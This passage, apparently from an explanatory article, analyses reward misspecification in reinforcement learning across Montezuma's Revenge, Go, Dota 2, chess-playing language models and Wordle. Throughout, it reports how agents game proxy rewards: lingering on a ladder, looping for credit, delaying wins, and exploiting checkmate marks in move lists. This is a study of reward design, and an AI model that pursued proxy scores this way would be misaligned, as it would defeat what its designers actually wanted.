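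The original agents were partly protected because labelling continued while they trained. If an agent began to linger on the ladder, clips of this would soon reach the annotator program, which would rank them no higher than any other clip without points. Training on those rankings would then lower the reward model's prediction for the ladder. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent hacking only when they stopped the feedback. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) recommends continuing feedback for this reason, but calls it an open question whether better reward models can prevent such exploits in practice.

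Continuing feedback helps less when the annotators' own preferences are the problem. In Pong and Breakout, the human annotators prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so an agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", where agents got stuck repeating useless behaviour. More labels from the same people would have reinforced these preferences.

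### Why people prefer promising positions

In Marklund and Van Roy (2024), *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, the explanation for such preferences is that people judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next. Someone comparing two short clips of chess will often prefer the one in which the opponent loses a queen, even if winning is all that person cares about. The formula that Ibarz and colleagues used assumes that only the rewards within the clip matter. Marklund and Van Roy propose that people go by the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the value of the final position:

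$$r(s_0) + r(s_1) + \dots + r(s_{T-1}) + V(s_T)$$

If people prefer clips that end in promising positions, but the learning method assumes they compare only the reward within each clip, the method will attribute their preference to that reward and so assign reward to the promising positions themselves. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call this *conflating* reward and value. They give the example of the ladder, where a video shows high predicted reward while the agent climbs. They treat the missed jumps in Private Eye as a separate fault, in which the reward model misclassifies a near miss as a catch.

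The ladder is a weak example of human anticipation, because the frozen reward model almost certainly learned from the program's labels, which were based only on points. Ibarz and colleagues took each frozen model from the best of several runs, and they had only one run with human labels. The early reward on the ladder more likely came from the imprecise timing, while the exploring and the ball-hitting fit the account of human preferences better. Either way, the agent gets a reward for being where success usually follows.

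### A halfway state worth staying in

The damage such a reward can do depends on the game. Marklund and colleagues show this with three states, which they call the common state, the instrumental goal (here, the halfway state) and the terminal goal. On each turn the agent either moves or stays. A move from the common state reaches the halfway state with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise fails. A move from the halfway state always reaches the goal, and the agent always returns from the goal to the common state. The true rewards are 0 in the common state, −1 in the halfway state and $M$ at the goal.

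An agent that always moves spends an average of $1/\varepsilon$ turns in the common state, then one turn in each of the other two states. With $\varepsilon = 1/15$ and $M = 20$, a round trip takes 17 turns on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or about 1.12 per turn. An agent that stays in the halfway state forever earns −1 per turn, the worst possible average.

Now let a proxy give $\hat r_1$, $\hat r_2$ and $\hat r_3$ in the three states. Staying halfway earns $\hat r_2$ on every turn, so it beats the round trip if

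$$\hat r_2 > \frac{\hat r_1/\varepsilon + \hat r_2 + \hat r_3}{1/\varepsilon + 2}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1/\varepsilon + 2$, subtracting $\hat r_2$ and then multiplying by $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\hat r_2 > \frac{\hat r_1 + \varepsilon \hat r_3}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the rewards in the common state and at the goal, and the goal's weight is small when $\varepsilon$ is small. (The halfway state must also pay more than the common state, or the agent would never leave the common state.)

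Suppose the proxy is correct except in the halfway state, so that $\hat r_1 = 0$ and $\hat r_3 = 20$. With $\varepsilon = 1/15$, staying in the halfway state earns more proxy reward than pursuing the goal once the halfway credit exceeds 20/16 = 1.25. With $\varepsilon = 1/100$, the threshold falls to 20/101, or about 0.2, which is a hundredth of the reward at the goal. The agent can collect the halfway credit on every turn but reaches the goal only about once in a hundred turns, so even a credit that a designer might well think harmless can make staying the better choice under the proxy.

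### The degree of conflation

In this example the designer simply chose a credit for the halfway state. To describe a reward that mixes in value everywhere, Marklund and colleagues define the *degree of conflation* $\beta$. A proxy $\hat r$ has degree $\beta$, a number above 0 and at most 1, if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive number $c$ and some number $k$. These two allow for differences of scale and starting point, which do not affect which policy has the highest average. $V_*$ is the value of a state under optimal play. Since this game never ends, total reward grows without limit, so the definition of $V_*$ counts only how far rewards exceed or fall short of the best average.

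With $\varepsilon = 1/15$ and $M = 20$, the best average is 19/17, or 1.12. The values satisfy

$$V_*(2) - V_*(1) = \frac{1.12}{\varepsilon} \approx 16.8, \qquad V_*(3) - V_*(2) = 1 + 1.12 \approx 2.1$$

An agent in the common state needs 15 turns on average to reach the halfway state, and each of those turns earns 1.12 less than the best average reward. An agent in the halfway state still has to take a penalty of 1 and needs one more turn to reach the goal. The halfway state's value is therefore close to the goal's, even though its reward is the lowest of the three states.

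The table sets the value of the common state to 0 and mixes reward and value with $c = 1$ and $k = 0$.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy, $\beta = 0.1$ | Proxy, $\beta = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | −1 | 16.8 | 0.78 | 1.66 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.89 | 19.83 |

Under both proxies, staying halfway earns more proxy reward than making the round trip once the halfway reward exceeds about 1.24. At $\beta = 0.1$, the agent that maximises the proxy still makes the round trip and earns the highest possible true average, but at $\beta = 0.15$ it stays halfway and earns the lowest. The switch happens at a $\beta$ of about 0.126, and the true average doesn't gradually decline beforehand, so the designer gets no warning. With $\varepsilon = 1/100$, the switch happens at about 0.061.

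Marklund and colleagues prove that no fixed degree of conflation is small enough to be safe in every version of this example. For any minimum degree $\beta_*$ above zero, if $M is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough, every policy that maximises a proxy with at least that degree of conflation has a true average of −1. Their proof uses $\varepsilon < \beta_*/3$ and $M > 9/\beta_*^2$, so a degree of 0.1 requires a reward of more than 900 at the goal, although the figures above show that a reward of 20 can be enough.

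The theorem needs both conditions. If $M$ stays at 20, the threshold for $\beta$ never falls below 0.05, however small $\varepsilon$ is, because the value mixed into the halfway reward must first offset the penalty of 1. If $\varepsilon$ stays at 1/15, the threshold never falls below about 0.07, however large the reward at the goal is.

### From three states to real games

Under the conditions of a second theorem, reward learning conflates reward with value as strongly as possible. People compare single moves from the same state, choose by bootstrapped return, and supply unlimited data that links all the states. Both clips then begin with the same reward, which cancels, so the choice depends only on the value of the state that each move leads to. A method that assumes people ignore the future will learn that value as the reward, apart from a constant, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$. In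 the three-state example with $\varepsilon = 1/15$, $\beta = 1$ leads to the worst outcome whenever the goal's reward is above about 1.08.

Longer clips give more information about the rewards themselves, and the method then learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that this also leads to severe misalignment, but their theorem covers only comparisons of single moves.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make the three-state example so sensitive. Some states give a high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and others have a high value and are easy to revisit but give rewards well below average. The key seems to fit the first description, since taking it is normally a single event, and the ladder the second, since the agent can stand on it for as long as it likes without earning points. Marklund and colleagues also write that the game ends after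 the level, which is incorrect. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (2018), a post with Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune as its senior authors, describes the best previous algorithm as having solved the *first* level, in one of ten tries. But an agent that reaches later levels still can't take the first key repeatedly.

No one has yet proved that every game with these two properties is this sensitive, and Marklund and colleagues leave that for future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real games, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of true reward and value. For Montezuma's Revenge, they offer a plausible interpretation of a video but do not measure $\beta$. Measuring it would require the optimal value of every screen the agent might see.

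One possible remedy is to learn reward and value as separate functions. Marklund and Van Roy fit both to people's choices and then train the agent only on the reward. They prove that if the choices meet two consistency conditions, any pair of functions that explains all the choices contains a reward that expresses the person's real goals, even if the person's beliefs about the game are wrong. For example, someone who wants a robot to reach treasure quickly might wrongly believe that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right, next to the treasure. That person will prefer clips in which the robot heads left. The method can attribute this preference to a high value at the left edge, whereas an ordinary reward learner would assign a reward there.

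However, the comparisons must contain enough information to separate the two functions. If the reward depends only on the state and people compare only single moves from the same state, the reward cancels out of every comparison, and no method can recover it from those choices.

OpenAI trained an agent to reach the key without any reward for the ladder. It started the agent near the end of a recorded game and, once the agent could consistently finish from there, moved the starting point back, first to halfway up the ladder, then to before the skull, then to the rope. Like imitation, this needs a recording of someone reaching the key.

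### Three uses of the same estimate

Despite the trouble on the ladder, knowing the value of each state is still useful to a designer, but it matters how that knowledge enters the reward. In the earlier three-state example, with $\varepsilon = 1/15$ and $M = 20$, suppose the designer knows the values exactly.

| How the designer uses the value | Average per turn, staying halfway | Average per turn, always moving |
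|---|---|---|
| As the reward for each visit | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| As a potential, added to the true reward | −1 | 1.12 |
| To calculate optimal advantage, used as the reward | −2.12 | 0 |

If the value is used as the reward, staying halfway is by far the best policy. If it is used as a potential, both policies keep their true averages, as expected from the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell.

The *optimal advantage* of a move is the amount by which it falls short of the best move available:

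$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The optimal advantage is zero for the best move and negative for any other. (It differs from the advantage in GRPO, which compares an attempt with the rest of its group.) Staying in the halfway state has an optimal advantage of −2.12, because the agent incurs another penalty of 1 and uses up a turn that would otherwise be worth 1.12 on average.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove that using the exact optimal advantage as the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. No policy can earn a total reward above zero, and a policy reaches zero only by choosing a best move every time. This holds for any discount factor. They also show that this reward is the same as the one produced by potential-based shaping with the optimal value as the potential. Each reward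 indicates whether the move was a good one, so the agent does not have to look ahead.

Knox and colleagues think that people tend to judge clips by how far the moves fall short of the best ones. In a game without chance, this gives the same preferences as the bootstrapped return for two clips that start from the same state, because the two scores differ only by the value of that state. Whether an ordinary method then learns value or advantage depends partly on what its reward model can represent. Marklund and colleagues' theorem attaches rewards to states, while Knox and colleagues attach them to moves. Ibarz and colleagues' reward model took the screen as input but not the agent's action, so it could penalise a bad move only when the move showed on screen.

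### When the advantage is only approximate

If every estimate of a learned advantage is too high by the same amount, comparisons between clips of equal length come out the same, so the labels cannot correct the error. But the error increases how much the agent gains by prolonging the game.

Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point per move. A step away from the exit has an optimal advantage of −2, because it uses a move and adds another to the route, and the step back has an advantage of 0. If every estimate is too high by 1.5, the two steps earn rewards of −0.5 and 1.5. The agent gains 1 point each time it steps back and forth, so without discounting it will never leave. If every estimate is too low, an agent may rush to end a game that it should keep playing. An agent that picks the move with the highest estimated advantage has neither problem, because adding the same amount to every move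 leaves their order unchanged.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small gridworlds, with preferences generated by a program. They compared agents that picked the move with the highest estimate against agents that treated the estimates as rewards and maximised their total. The two did equally well in all but 75 of 1,080 runs. The researchers had predicted that the difference would depend on whether the loop with the highest total reward in the game had a positive or negative total, and 73 of the 75 runs matched this prediction. They reduced the error, but did not eliminate it, by including clips that continue after the end of a game, where every further step earns zero.

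Marklund and colleagues summarise these results as showing that an agent trained on an approximate advantage fares poorly. But Knox and colleagues found the mistake "surprisingly less harmful" than they had expected, and agents even learned faster from the approximate advantage than from the true reward. They warn that when the mistake does cause problems, it often gives an agent an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of the game. Which of these it does depends on whether the loop with the highest total reward has a positive or negative total, and they have not worked out what determines this. They recommend choosing the move with the highest estimated advantage directly, which avoids the loops and is also simpler.

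## Go, chess and Dota 2: credit for material, margin and winning chances

Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and still lose the game, which suggests that an agent trained to win should get no partial credit. Google DeepMind based the reward for its Go program, AlphaGo, only on whether it won or lost. Other designers have given partial credit despite the risk. KataGo, a later Go program, got a bonus for winning by a larger margin, OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 from credit for gold and towers, and several groups have trained language models on scores for single chess moves. Although their rewards have little in common, none of these agents ended up collecting partial credit at the expense of winning, as the boat in the lagoon did.

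### Winning by half a point

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The player who moves second gets extra points, called *komi*. A komi of 7.5 rules out draws.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, gave AlphaGo a reward of zero on every move before the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A reward this sparse can leave a weak agent with nothing to learn from. But AlphaGo did not start as a beginner, because the researchers had first trained it to predict expert moves in 30 million positions from human games. It also played against earlier versions of itself, so wins were never rare. After further training on wins and losses, its policy won more than 80% of games against the version that only imitated humans.

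In May 2017, AlphaGo beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. In VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, explains that the program maximises its probability of winning rather than the size of the win, so it takes whichever path it rates as most certain. The mathematics magazine Chalkdust quotes a similar remark from *Nature*, that AlphaGo sometimes plays moves that lose material because its only goal is to reach winning positions.

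Caution accounts for only some of the lost points. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trace AlphaGo's poor endgame moves to indifference. Once a game is nearly decided, good and bad moves have almost the same probability of winning, so a program that looks only at this probability can hardly tell them apart. They model it as an S-shaped function of the expected lead:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta \times \text{lead}}}$$

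Here $\beta$ is larger when the estimate of the lead is more reliable. With $\beta = 0.5$, a player who is 20 points ahead and loses 5 of them goes from a 99.995% chance of winning to 99.94%. In a close game, losing 5 points could turn a lead of 2.5 into a deficit of 2.5 and cut the chance of winning from 78% to 22%.

The curve is just as flat for a player who is far behind. In 2016, AlphaGo lost one game of its match against Lee Sedol. *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016) describes how AlphaGo's play collapsed once it no longer had a clear path to victory. It made threats that Lee could easily refute and that cost it points or future opportunities.

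If the true objective is to win, a half-point victory is as good as any other. But people also use Go programs to study the game, and a program that wastes points in won positions is a poor example of endgame play. The win-or-loss reward is misspecified for that purpose. According to Morandin and colleagues, rewarding only the margin makes training unstable, because a single point can change the winner.

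The Go program SAI chooses moves by their probability of winning, but it can evaluate them as if its lead were smaller than it is. This puts the comparison on the steep part of the curve relating score to winning probability, where each point changes the probability more. In the extreme setting, SAI treats every game as even and tries to gain every point it can. On a 9 by 9 board, it won by large margins when set to do so, and it beat a professional-level player despite a handicap of 6 extra points.

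### The price of a point in KataGo

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, kept the win-or-loss reward for KataGo and added a smaller one for the margin. The aim was to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games, where one side starts with an advantage. If $x$ is the final lead in points, which is negative for a loss, KataGo's utility is

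$$U(x) = \text{sign}(x) + c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, $b$ is the width of the board and $c$ sets the weight of the margin. Wu used 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. KataGo picks its moves by searching possible continuations, and before each search it sets $x_0$ to the score its network predicts from the current position. The arctangent is steep near $x_0$ and flattens out far from it, so likely gains of a few points add more than a slim chance of an enormous gain.

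This formula fixes how much winning probability KataGo should give up for a larger margin. If the probability of winning is $p$, the first term averages $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so giving up $\Delta p$ of probability costs $2\Delta p$. Raising the expected finish from $x_0$ to $x_0 + m$ adds about $c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(m/b)$. The two are equal when

$$\Delta p = \frac{c}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{m}{b}\right)$$

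On a 19 by 19 board, this gives the following prices, in percentage points of winning probability.

| Extra margin, in points | Price at $c = 0.5$ | Price at $c = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 12.9 | 10.3 |
| 50 | 19.2 | 15.4 |

These amounts can be large enough to make KataGo risk a certain win. Suppose it can win by 10.5 points for certain, or start a fight that will gain 20 points if it goes well and lose 20 if it goes badly. Losing 20 points would turn the win into a loss. At $c = 0.4$, the fight has the higher utility if the chance of its going badly is below about 8.6%. An agent that maximised only its chance of winning would refuse the fight if there were any risk of losing, and one that maximised only the margin would accept a risk of up to 50%.

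Because the bonus always lies between $-c$ and $c$, the move with the highest utility never has a winning probability more than $c$ below the best available. This guarantee is weak, since $c = 0.4$ allows a loss of up to 40 percentage points, and it applies only to a single search. KataGo recentres the curve before every move, so it always values the next point at the steepest rate. At $c = 0.4$, thirty separate gains of one point would justify giving up a total of 20 percentage points of winning probability, compared with 13 for a single gain of 30 points.

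But the bonus often doesn't reduce the chance of winning. If two endgame moves both win 99.9% of the time, the bonus gives higher utility to the one that keeps an extra point. In a lost position, it likewise makes a hopeless threat that loses points worse than a move that keeps them. Wu notes that the score can still give the network a useful signal in games that are already won or lost.

KataGo, trained with the bonus, won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, after training with about a fiftieth as much computation. The result shows that the bonus didn't prevent strong play, but not whether KataGo would have won more games without it, because KataGo differed from ELF in many other ways.

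Wu also used the score in a way that does not change what the agent maximises. KataGo's network learns to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board, as well as who will win. A program that loses because it misjudged one corner then gets an error signal about that corner, and not just the news that it lost. Without these extra predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. (Some of that difference may come from the bonus, which depends on the predicted score.)

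*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo with a program that solves certain endgames exactly. In 125 positions with a single best kind of move, a strong version of KataGo with a short search found a winning move 97.6% of the time, but the locally most valuable move only 85% of the time. In a second set of 345 positions, the figures were 100% and 73.8%. Husna and Müller infer that KataGo concentrates on finding any win. Choosing a less valuable move does not always lose points in the end, so these results don't prove that the bonus fails, but the bonus evidently does not make KataGo play endgames perfectly.

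### Gold, towers and team spirit

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight for about 45 minutes, with each player controlling one hero. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy's base. Heroes collect gold from creeps, computer-controlled units that arrive constantly, and spend it on items that make them stronger.

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by playing against itself, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. The designers restricted the game to 17 of its 117 heroes. As in Go, self-play meant that half the players won each game. But each game involved about 20,000 decisions, and a single result reveals very little about which ones mattered.

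Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave credit for things that players generally agree are good. They drew up the list from their own knowledge of the game at the start of the project and changed it only slightly afterwards. All the credit except the reward for winning is multiplied by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play. The table shows some of the weights and their values at different times.

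| Event | Listed weight | At 10 minutes | At 20 minutes | At 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.78 |
| Gaining 1,000 experience | 2 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | 1.35 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.78 |
| Dying | −1 | −0.6 | −0.36 | −0.13 |

Every hero on the team gets the reward for a win or a building, while gold, experience and deaths count only for the hero concerned. Killing an enemy hero has a weight of −0.6 because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which already earn credit. The negative weight keeps the total reward for a kill from getting too large.

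Berner and colleagues introduced the shrinking factor because heroes become far more powerful during a game. Late fights would otherwise produce so much credit that the agent would learn little about the opening. The factor also makes winning count for more relative to other rewards late in the game, when the outcome is decided.

The Dota 2 agent's designers modelled the credit loosely on potential-based shaping, but acknowledge that its guarantees do not apply. Credit for health is close to the proper form, because a hero loses it when wounded and regains it when healed. Credit for gold is not, because a hero keeps it after spending or losing the gold. New creeps keep arriving, so the agent can keep earning credit for gold, much as an agent in CoastRunners can keep hitting targets that reappear.

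Two further rules determine who gets the credit. The first makes the game zero-sum by subtracting the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. If both teams collect gold at the same rate, the credit cancels. A win becomes +5 for each winner and −5 for each loser, and a hero's death, at full weight, is worth +0.2 to each opponent.

The second rule shares credit within the team. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

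$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

where $\tau$ is a number from 0 to 1 called *team spirit*. Suppose one hero earns 6 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 1.2. With $\tau = 0.3$, the first hero receives 4.56 and each of the others 0.36. With $\tau = 1$, all five receive 1.2.

Full sharing matches the true objective best, because only the team can win. But it rewards a hero for things that teammates did, which makes learning harder. In short experiments, agents with no sharing improved fastest at first, but agents with the sharing parameter $\tau$ set to 0.3 or 0.5 soon overtook them. In its two long training runs, OpenAI started $\tau$ at 0.3 and raised it to 0.8 in one and 1.0 in the other.

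In a small-scale experiment, Berner and colleagues also trained an agent that was rewarded only for winning or losing. It learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, which surprised them. On their rating scale, a gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins 80% of games. The hand-written program rates a little over 100, the win-only agent reached 155, and the version that beat OG, which had vastly more training, rates 254.

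The win-only agent needed much more experience than an agent with partial credit to reach the same rating. It played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end, as one might expect when the only reward comes at the end. Berner and colleagues also gave it a much longer discount horizon, an hour instead of three minutes, so the agents differed in more than their rewards. The experiment suggests that partial credit mainly saved training time, but it was too small to show whether an agent trained only on wins would eventually reach the level of the champions.

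The partial credit did not always lead to good play. At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in one of the map's three lanes and fought anyone who came near. This earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team gave up the resources in the other lanes. The designers then assigned heroes to lanes at random and subtracted 0.15 from a hero's reward for every second it spent in the wrong lane. At full weight, that is 9 points a minute, nearly twice the reward for winning. A later comparison showed that this penalty had made little difference, so the agents may well have stopped grouping together without it.

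### Scoring single chess moves

A language model learning chess starts out much weaker than AlphaGo did, since it may not even know which moves are legal. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. Each prompt gave the position and listed the legal moves. The model reasoned in words before choosing a move, and GRPO compared eight attempts at the same position.

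The sparse reward was 1 for the puzzle's correct move and 0 for any other. The dense reward was a separate network's estimate of the model's chance of winning after its move, so an estimated 67% chance gave a reward of 0.67. That network had learned from 15 billion moves rated by Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and solved 95.4% of puzzles. Both versions also added 0.1 for the right answer format and 0.1 for writing in English.

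The dense reward is a value, and the earlier analysis of Montezuma's Revenge showed that using value as a reward can be dangerous. Doing so is safe here because each attempt is a single move, so the model receives the value only once and maximizes its reward by choosing the best move. All eight attempts also start from the same position, and GRPO subtracts their average reward, so only the differences between moves affect training. If a model received this reward on every move of a whole game, it could earn more by delaying a win. Shuffling pieces for 20 moves in a position worth 0.95 would earn 19, compared with 1 for an immediate checkmate.

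Hwang and colleagues tested the models on 10,000 other puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the model found every move. Models trained with the dense reward generally solved more puzzles than those trained with the sparse reward or trained to copy the correct moves. Under the sparse reward, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B failed completely.

A lack of correct answers may not fully explain those failures. A model that guesses at random among 35 legal moves has about a 21% chance of getting at least one correct answer in a group of eight. The published sample answers from both models are incoherent and contain no moves, so training may have damaged the models' ability to answer at all.

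Even with the dense reward, accuracy levelled off at 25–30%. Chess networks rated 1800, about the strength of a good club player, reach 66.5% accuracy. Hwang and colleagues tried to get past the plateau by first fine-tuning two of the models on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model. The reasoning became more thorough, but accuracy did not improve, and Llama's fell.

They attribute the plateau to a lack of chess knowledge. Asked to write out the position after one to five given moves, every model scored 0%. Asked which of two moves was better, the best scored 53.7%, hardly more than a coin toss. Changing the form of the credit didn't help either. Rewards based on a move's rank among the legal moves led to about the same final accuracy as rewards based on its winning probability. (As printed, their formula for the rank reward gives 0 to the best move and 1 to the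 worst, presumably a slip.)

The puzzle scores may also overstate how much chess the models learned. Standard chess notation marks a check with a plus sign and a checkmate with a hash sign, and the list of legal moves in the prompt included these marks. A model could solve some puzzles by favouring marked moves without understanding the position. In one sample answer, a trained model described a move marked as checkmate as risky, then played it. When Hwang and colleagues switched to a notation without the marks, performance dropped sharply, which they attributed to the models having seen that notation less often. *VAM* (2026), a follow-up study, used the unmarked notation because the marks can serve as tactical hints.

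*VAM* also compares several ways to turn Stockfish's evaluations into a reward. One is the probability of winning, and another is the expected score, which adds half the probability of a draw. These two rewards can rank moves differently. A move that leads to a certain draw has an expected score of 0.5 but no chance of winning, while a gamble that wins 30% of the time and otherwise loses scores 0.3 on both measures. A model rewarded only for its probability of winning should therefore choose the gamble, even in positions where a tournament player would take the draw.

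Finer credit does not always help. *ChessArena* (2025) trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, and found that a continuous reward for move quality did much worse than a discrete one. It suggests this is because a model benefits only from learning the few best moves. GRPO may add to the problem because it can give a tiny difference in reward as much weight as the difference between a win and a loss. In a position where nearly every move wins, the model may then learn from differences that are only evaluation errors.

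Other studies give credit for making legal moves. In *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a legal move earns 1, an illegal move earns a negative reward that is milder if the move is close to a legal one, and badly formed text earns −1. This reward cannot teach a model to prefer good moves, since all legal moves earn the same. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) shows that a model can make more legal moves without choosing the best move more often, so measuring only legality can overstate its progress at chess. Across four versions of a model, the share of legal moves rose from 38% to 61%, and reinforcement learning eliminated false claims of checkmate, but every version chose Stockfish's top move only 9–10% of the time.

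### Why the credit stayed close to winning

The three main cases share fewer safeguards than one might expect.

| | KataGo | OpenAI Five | Hwang and colleagues' chess models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the partial credit bounded? | Yes, by $c$ | No fixed limit | Yes, between 0 and 1 |
| Does winning outweigh it? | Yes | Not reliably | No reward for winning |
| Is the credit zero-sum? | Nearly | Yes, by subtraction | No opponent in training |
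| What judges progress? | A network trained on game results | Weights set by hand | A network trained on Stockfish's ratings |
| What tests success? | Games | Games | Puzzles |

A dominant reward for winning cannot be the general explanation, because in OpenAI Five, a hero that gained 2,000 gold in the first ten minutes earned more reward than it would for winning the game. The size of a single reward matters less than how often the agent can collect it. KataGo receives its bonus once, for the final score, and each attempt in the chess training ended after one move, so in both cases the limit on a single reward also limits the total.

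OpenAI Five had no such protection, so its heroes might have delayed winning to collect more gold. Suppose a team could win after 30 minutes but waits three minutes longer. At a horizon of 180 seconds, a reward three minutes away counts for about 37% of its value, so each hero loses 3.2 points by waiting. Each piece of gold is worth 0.0013 points at that stage. To make up the loss, each hero would need to gain about 2,400 more gold than the average enemy in those three minutes, while risking a game the team could already have won. At a six-minute horizon, about 1,500 gold would be enough. But when Berner and colleagues lengthened a trained agent's horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes, it won more games, so stalling doesn't seem to have become a problem.

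In Dota 2, subtracting the opponents' reward helps because a team gets nothing for gold that both sides collect. It would not have fixed the problem in the boat race. If two boats circled in separate lagoons and each subtracted the other's score, both would end with zero. A boat that left to finish the race would score less than its rival and end below zero, so both would keep circling. A Dota 2 team that only collects gold faces opponents who can attack it, take its towers and end the game, and self-play makes those opponents stronger as the agent improves. This pressure is probably a better explanation than the subtraction for why the agent did not settle for collecting gold, but no experiment separates the two. Berner and colleagues say they settled many details, including some large ones, without full comparisons.

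An accurate evaluator matters most in the chess studies, where nothing else connects the reward to winning. The network that scored the moves was far better at chess than the models trained on its scores. That gap may have prevented hacking, since a model that cannot keep track of the pieces is unlikely to find positions that the network misjudges, though a stronger player might. KataGo misjudges some positions too, even though its evaluations are learned from the results of real games. In one endgame puzzle, Husna and Müller found that KataGo gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning, including the one that wins by force.

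Testing an agent by its game results can expose exploitation of partial credit, though it does not remove the incentive. OpenAI played its latest agent against a pool of 83 older ones throughout training and updated the agent's rating about every two hours. KataGo went further, replacing its network only if the new one won at least 100 of 200 games against the old one. A network that had learned to win by larger margins but less often would tend to fail this test. However, the test can't reliably catch small declines. A network that wins 47% of its games against the old one still has about a 22% chance of passing.

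The results of such tests also depend on the opponents. Husna and Müller cite work by Wang and colleagues, who trained programs to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. These programs won over 99% of games against KataGo without search and over 97% when it searched a little. KataGo's own test games had not removed those weaknesses, since both players came from the same training run and were likely to share them.

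## Wordle: how tile scores rank good and bad guesses

In the chess studies, each attempt was a single move with a single score. A game of Wordle can last six guesses, and every guess produces a partial result. The designer has to decide how much each result is worth and how to combine results across guesses. Either decision can make a losing plan score higher than a winning one.

### Credit for coloured tiles

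The player has six guesses to find a secret five-letter word, and the game colours the letters after each guess. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Wordle with GRPO using TRL*, a tutorial on training a language model to play, lists the colours: green for a letter in the right place, yellow for a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word, and grey for a letter that is not in it. If a guess contains a letter twice and the secret word has it once, only one copy turns green or yellow.

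The usual partial credit is a fixed amount for each green tile and a smaller one for each yellow. One open-source Wordle environment for language models gives 0.2 per green and 0.1 per yellow. It counts only the latest guess, and only if the player has not solved the word. Solving the word earns 1, plus a speed bonus of 1 divided by the number of guesses, so a win in three guesses earns 1.33. (Following the answer format earns up to 0.2 more, whether the player wins or loses.)

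Under these rules, the best possible loss earns 0.8 for tiles and the slowest possible win earns 1.17. Every win therefore ranks above every loss, and tile scores affect only how losses rank against one another.

The tutorial's program also overwrites the stored reward after every guess and sets it to zero after an illegal one, so a player who ends on an illegal word gets no credit for earlier progress. The program trains with two games per group, so if the reward includes tile credit, one extra yellow tile can count as much as a win under GRPO.

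### Eight words and three guesses

Suppose the player has three guesses left and knows that the word ends in IGHT. Eight words remain, all equally likely: EIGHT, FIGHT, LIGHT, MIGHT, NIGHT, RIGHT, SIGHT and TIGHT.

Trying the eight words in turn wins 3 times in 8, because three guesses cover three of them.

A better plan starts with FILMS, which cannot be the answer but tests four possible first letters. If one of them is correct, its tile shows which, and the player can win on the next guess. Otherwise the first letter must be E, N, R or T, and guessing ENTER shows which.

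| Secret word | Tiles for FILMS | Tiles for ENTER | Total tile credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIGHT | Green F, green I | Not needed | 0.4 |
| LIGHT, MIGHT or SIGHT | Green I, one yellow | Not needed | 0.3 |
| EIGHT | Green I | Green E, yellow T | 0.5 |
| NIGHT | Green I | Yellow N, yellow T | 0.4 |
| RIGHT | Green I | Yellow R, yellow T | 0.4 |
| TIGHT | Green I | Yellow T | 0.3 |

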